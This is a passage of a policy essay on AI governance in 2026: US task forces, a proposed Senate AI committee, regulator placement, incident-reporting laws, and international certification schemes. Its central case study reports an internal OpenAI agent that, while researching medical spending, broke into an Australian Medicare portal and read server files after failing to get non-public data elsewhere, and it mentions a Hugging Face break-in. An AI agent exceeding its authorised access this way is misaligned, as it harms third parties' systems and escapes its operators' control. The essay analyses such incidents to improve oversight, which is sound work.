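That autumn, President Trump set up a task force on "super intelligence," his preferred term for AI, and in October he made Jay Clayton his AI czar. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-SEC Chief Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that Clayton had earlier been chairman of the SEC and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been Director of National Intelligence only since the summer.

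The task force has 120 days to advise the president, so its advice should come by about early February 2027. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the group includes both sides of the administration's debate over AI oversight. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, which have now covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that rules will slow development or reduce competition.

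A chairman with the president's backing could settle some of these questions quickly, such as which office a developer should call after an accident. Clayton has practice in coordinating agencies from his other job, which Congress created in 2004 to make the intelligence agencies share information. But the NSA is one of those agencies, so he has a stake in whether it or CAISI should test models and would find it hard to judge impartially.

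The task force can't create new powers. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Ashley Gold, 2026) says the task force is focusing on how to use current law, which leaves the gaps in that law. Its co-chairman, Scott Kupor, suggested to Curi that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. That could work well for AI in banks or factories, but it would leave the same gap in regulating AI development as in Britain.

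### The dispute over a Senate committee

Congress also struggles to coordinate. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that disputes over which committees should lead were slowing bills that both parties said they wanted. Freeman and Rossi would predict this, because a committee that lets a rival write the law will probably also lose oversight of the new regulator.

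In September, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI that could subpoena executives, their communications and their companies' finances. Senator Ben Ray Luján also wanted a bipartisan select committee to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to get rules in place quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). The day before, Senator John Hickenlooper had asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda for the first day.

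A select committee would give a few senators time to learn the subject and a staff able to handle secret evidence. With subpoena power, it could compel answers from OpenAI that fifteen attorneys general could only request in their August letter. But it could also become one more body demanding the same documents. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. Congress mostly didn't follow the commission's advice to consolidate them.

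The Senate Intelligence Committee is a better precedent for an AI committee. The Senate created it in 1976, after investigations into abuses by the spy agencies, and gave it power over legislation as well as hearings. It also reserved seats for members of the older committees with a claim on the subject, which made the loss of jurisdiction easier to accept. An AI committee designed this way could save time. One that could only hold hearings would not resolve the disputes over legislation, and might delay a bill while its members were still hiring staff.

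### Where a lead regulator should sit

If Congress chooses one lead agency, the choice of department will affect what the agency notices and whom it is afraid to offend. The usual American cautionary example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 had to both promote civilian nuclear power and decide whether reactors were safe. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down its own scientists' doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it, gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and put research and weapons in a separate agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

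The split meant that the staff no longer answered to a boss who wanted more reactors, but their habits did not change immediately. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator. The operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning after a similar valve failure at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, much as OpenAI's warning in May 2026 did not reach the people who restarted its tests. Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency concerned only with safety says no too often because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity.

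| Host | Expertise | Secrecy | Conflict of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | CAISI's testers and the export control staff | Can publish, but needs help with classified work | Promotes American business |
| Energy Department | Weapons scientists, biologists and supercomputers | Long experience with classified work | Partner of AI companies |
| SEC | Disclosure, audits and supervision of FINRA | Used to business secrets more than classified ones | Serves investors, who may profit from speed |
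| NSA | Hacking and computer security | Keeps secrets well, explains decisions badly | Also breaks into foreign computers |
| New agency | Would have to recruit or take over CAISI | Depends on its statute | Smallest, if safety is its only job |

The Commerce Department is the easiest choice because the testers already work there, and the revised FRONTIER Act would put its Office of AI Security there too. But the department's stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which puts it uncomfortably close to the Atomic Energy Commission's position. Transformer reports that this has led some lawmakers to consider moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

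The Energy Department could test a model's knowledge of biology or weapons better than almost anyone. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so as a regulator it would be overseeing its own partners. It would be more useful testing models for a separate regulator.

Kupor and other officials see promise in securities law. If outside auditors reported directly to a company's board, directors who ignored a warning and reassured investors could face serious legal trouble. That threat might influence managers more than a $1 million state fine. But securities law protects investors rather than the general public, so the SEC is better suited to supporting another agency than to leading.

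The NSA's conflict of interest is less obvious. Part of its work is finding and exploiting flaws in foreign computers, so it might want to use a model that is dangerously good at this. If its staff recommended keeping such a model from the public, outsiders could not tell whether their reasons were sound, selfish, or both.

A new agency would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, helped by staff from existing regulators, and an AI agency that absorbed CAISI might open about as quickly. It would not automatically be independent of the White House. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's single director at will, so what happened to Burns could also happen at an AI agency. A statute could still require the agency to publish its findings, which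 would make a political dismissal more damaging to the president.

The conflict at the Commerce Department seems serious enough to justify a new agency, built around CAISI's staff, with the NSA and the Energy Department required to help. Congress would have to decide whether a second agency could also stop a dangerous test. Suppose the lead agency and the NSA, judging independently, each recognise 70% of dangerous tests but also raise a false alarm over 5% of harmless ones. If either can order a stop, they halt 91% of the dangerous tests and almost 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 49% and 0.25% if both must agree. A sensible law could use both rules, letting either agency stop a test for a few days but requiring both to agree to a longer stop.

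## Coordination between countries

Even a well-run lead agency in Washington might not have helped the Australian government when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its health data systems in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. No US or Australian law clearly required the company to tell Australia.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, describes an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of a public model. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved non-public data. It could also read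 some of the server's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched its old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

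The Australian government then added its own delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw four days later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

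The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, criticises when and how OpenAI disclosed the incident. It also finds that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising an incident like this. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider importance early on.

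### Who had to be told

Several laws on reporting incidents might seem relevant, but none clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Why it did not clearly apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | No qualifying injury or damage |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Exempts most testing before release |
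| Australia's Privacy Act | Organisations that hold personal information | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | No sign that personal information was exposed |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Larger businesses and infrastructure operators that pay a ransom | 72 hours | Nobody paid a ransom |
| US health privacy law | Health organisations | 60 days if more than 500 people are affected | No patient records |

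Under the first two laws, the report would have gone to California or the EU, not Australia. If SB 53 had applied and the reporting period had started on 12 August, California would have heard about the break-in by 27 August, two weeks before Australia did. California's office could have told the US federal government, but it had no duty to warn Australia, where the break-in happened.

The Australian laws have a different weakness, which is that they put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the breach or pays the ransom, as Protiviti (2026) describes for ransomware. Services Australia could not report a break-in it did not know about. OpenAI did not find out until August, and for about four weeks after that it was the only organisation that knew.

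British law might not have done better. Hall (2026), a data protection specialist writing in *Comment*, thinks a similar breach could have fallen below the UK's reporting threshold because it arguably caused no harm or distress. She prefers the threshold in the American health law, a fixed number of affected people, which leaves less to the judgement of the reporting organisation. But a threshold based on the number of affected patients would have missed the Medicare breach too, and that number would be a poor measure of how well a developer controls its agents.

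A legal duty does not guarantee a prompt report either. An Australian audit found that Services Australia took at least 50 days after learning of 117 of 165 data breaches to report them to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took 29 days to report, without a clear duty to do so.

### Australia's response

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal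 Law Changes* (2026) reports that the law may require security controls throughout development. Those controls would cover internal runs like the one that caused the Medicare breach.

The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. These include considering mandatory reporting of misbehaving models, with deadlines, and exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. Such protection should lead developers to report earlier and more candidly, but if it were too broad, a company could avoid any penalty for carelessness by reporting it.

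A third recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm. Prosecutors would have to show only that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent a break-in, not that anyone there intended one. A court would still need to know which steps are reasonable for a company testing an AI agent.

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Australia would also find it hard to enforce its rules against tests in San Francisco. It can threaten OpenAI's business in Australia, but it would have little leverage over a developer with no Australian customers or staff. If every country wrote its own reporting rule, a developer whose agents had broken into computers in twelve countries would have to meet twelve deadlines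 while still investigating.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a simpler model. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify any other country it might affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a similar convention for AI, OpenAI would report accidents to the US government, which would then warn Australia. Congress would first have to require developers to report to a federal office.

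### Two countries, strict or lax

A government loses little by warning another country about an accident. It can lose more by adopting strict rules, and it may hope that other governments will adopt them instead.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose two countries each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. Each strict country makes both countries safer, which is worth 4 to each. A country loses 3 by adopting strict rules. If only one country is strict, business worth 3 also moves from it to the other country.

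| Choices | Payoffs if business moves (A, B) | Payoffs if no business moves (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A strict, B lax | −2, 7 | 1, 4 |
| A lax, B strict | 7, −2 | 4, 1 |
| Both lax | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both countries are strict, each gets 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. If only A is strict, B gets 7, because it shares A's safety gain and takes A's business. If A is lax, B gets 0 by being lax and −2 by being strict. B therefore does better with lax rules whatever A does, and the same is true for A. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose lax rules and get 0, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both were strict.

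Now suppose that each strict country lets developers sell to its people only if they follow its rules everywhere. Developers then gain nothing by moving, so they stay. If A is strict, B now gets 5 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If A is lax, B gets 1 by being strict and 0 by being lax. Strict rules are now the better choice for both countries, even without a treaty.

Making market access conditional on following safety rules works when each country's own safety gain is larger than the cost of its rules. If the cost is larger than that gain but smaller than the benefit each country gets when both are strict, each would still do better by being lax, even if no business moved. The countries would then need an enforceable agreement. Market access also gives the EU more power than it gives a small country, since a developer might leave a small market.

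With the original costs, each country does better with strict rules as long as being the only strict one costs it less than 1 in lost business. The best choice therefore depends heavily on how many developers would move.

### Do AI developers relocate?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its main laboratories because of an AI safety law. In 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. SB 53 then took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen that law. But SB 53 costs little to comply with, and a company that accepts it might still move to avoid a licence that delayed every training run by six months.

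Companies have more often threatened to withdraw products than to move laboratories. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta did not have to move its researchers, and some of the harm fell on European customers. That harm is a disadvantage of strict rules, but withholding products does not help a country with lax rules attract a laboratory.

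Computing can move between countries much faster than laboratories can. After China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021, its share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to almost nothing in July, by a Cambridge University estimate, although some Chinese miners soon resumed in secret. The US share roughly doubled between April and August. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on American chips that they could not import. The same year, Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore after US officials had looked into an American investment in the company.

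All three moves involved outright bans or restrictions between rival powers, which are much harsher than a duty to contain tests. A Bitcoin mine also needs far fewer staff than a frontier laboratory. But the moves support the worry that a developer could avoid a training licence by renting chips abroad.

Economists have more systematic evidence from factories, having studied for decades whether strict pollution rules drive industry abroad. A 2017 review of this research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that the rules have some effect on trade and where plants are located, mostly in heavily polluting industries, but that the effect is small compared with that of factors such as transport costs and access to workers. AI companies may be more mobile than steelworks, but they also need access to workers.

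The evidence suggests that moderate safety rules would drive away less business than politicians fear. The fear can still discourage legislation, as it seems to have done in Britain, where Reynolds cited the risk of losing access to new models as a reason not to legislate alone. Governments also want AI investment for its own sake. The Australian review recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia because this would give the government more influence over them. But a company that employs thousands of Australians could also influence the government by threatening to leave.

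The United States and China each fear that the other will gain a military advantage, which probably worries them more than business does. Making market access depend on good behaviour doesn't reduce that fear. To hold back, each would have to believe that its rival was also holding back.

### Secret tests and hidden training

A government could save a lot of work by relying on another country's tests, but only if it can see the results. The US framework for testing hacking ability is classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. An official in Canberra deciding whether Australian hospitals should use a new American model might therefore know only that it had been released. Institutes can share results confidentially, but a developer may be reluctant to let several governments share a list of its model's weaknesses.

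Different definitions cause trouble even between friendly governments. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's heaviest duties but falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", but it probably did not count as a critical safety incident in California, where OpenAI is based. Some rules may converge without a treaty, because governments copy one another. Ziosi and fellow researchers at Carnegie expect how California applies SB 53 to influence AI policy in other countries.

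Rival countries also need a way to check that the others are keeping their promises. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one for large training runs. Advanced chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training process, and inspectors would check it by examining a sample of chips and rerunning parts of the training. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on unregistered ones.

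If a country had a million AI chips and used 30,000 of them for a secret training run, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. If the run needed only 3,000 chips, the chance would fall to about 26%, and inspectors would have to check roughly 1,000 chips to get back to 95%. More efficient training therefore makes secret runs harder to detect, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models already needed less computation than many regulators had expected.

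Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect from outside a data centre, because the model spends much of it writing answers or using software, as it does for customers. Inspectors could learn more from the weights and training records, but these are what a developer most wants to hide from foreign spies. Engineers might be able to build equipment that confirms a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, but both sides would have to trust it.

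### Institutes, the UN and the US-China channel

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, Canada and Australia, but not China. They have run joint tests, including some of AI agents in several languages, to find out why two institutes might get different results from the same model. In December 2025, the network took a more modest name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

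This work is useful because governments cannot agree on a safety limit if they measure it differently. But the network has no power over developers and cannot require members to share information. Australia and the United States were both members in 2026, but Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach through its own government, nine days after OpenAI's email.

The United Nations includes nearly every country, but its AI bodies have little power. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research, which can give countries without their own experts a trustworthy account of the dangers, but it does not tell governments what to do and cannot inspect laboratories. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's proposed members. The Assembly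 scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Most of the countries behind such calls have no frontier developer of their own, so they would lose little from strict rules but also have little direct control over the companies those rules would cover.

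The United States and China both have frontier AI companies and the power to control them. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. Such a channel is probably the most valuable thing the two governments could set up soon, because neither has to reveal how it trains its models.

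Governments can only use the channel to share what they know, though. OpenAI's monitoring took more than a week to raise an alarm about the Hugging Face break-in, and no federal law requires developers to report such incidents to the US government. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

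In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, but accounts differ on what they agreed. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

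These accounts are consistent, but the commitment they describe would be hard to enforce because "human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone can switch the system off. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. Neither commitment covers how companies test their models.

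### Inspecting laboratories or certifying countries

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and limit how companies could use the results.

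The main job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, these countries declare their material and the agency's inspectors verify the declarations. National regulators license reactors and decide whether they are safe to run, and the IAEA's own safety standards are mostly advisory. An AI agency that set and enforced rules for sandboxes would need more power over national industries than the IAEA has.

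AI is harder to keep track of than uranium. A country needs the same chips for a chatbot as for a dangerous model, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Inspectors have failed even with uranium. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was regularly inspecting its declared sites, and the world learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. The agency could report such countries to the UN Security Council but could not force them to comply.

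The most serious difficulty with modelling an AI agency on nuclear inspections is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspections. They agreed to a system that mainly restrained other countries. Inspections that exempted the United States and China would miss nearly all frontier AI development, so an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting those two countries, which are the most able to refuse.

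Robert Trager and colleagues propose a different arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which a new International AI Organization would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, which is the market access condition from the two-country illustration. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. National regulators would do the inspections, so fewer foreigners would need to see a laboratory's secrets. The proposal excludes military AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept but means it would not restrain the most dangerous competition.

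Similar systems have changed how governments behave. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. A 2021 study by economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

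Countries can respond to this pressure by passing laws that look good and then neglecting them. An AI certifier would need to examine how a regulator had handled real incidents as well as its statute. It would also need standards for testing and internal deployment, because a certifier that checked only the safety of finished products would have missed what happened in Australia.

Certification seems more practical than an AI version of the IAEA, since a group of willing countries could begin without the United States or China. But it works only if those countries are willing to refuse products from a country that fails, and the United States would probably have failed any serious test in 2026. It had no federal office responsible for checking developers' sandboxes and no rule requiring developers to warn foreign victims. Australia and the other members would then have had to give up many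 of the world's strongest models, which seems unlikely over a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor.
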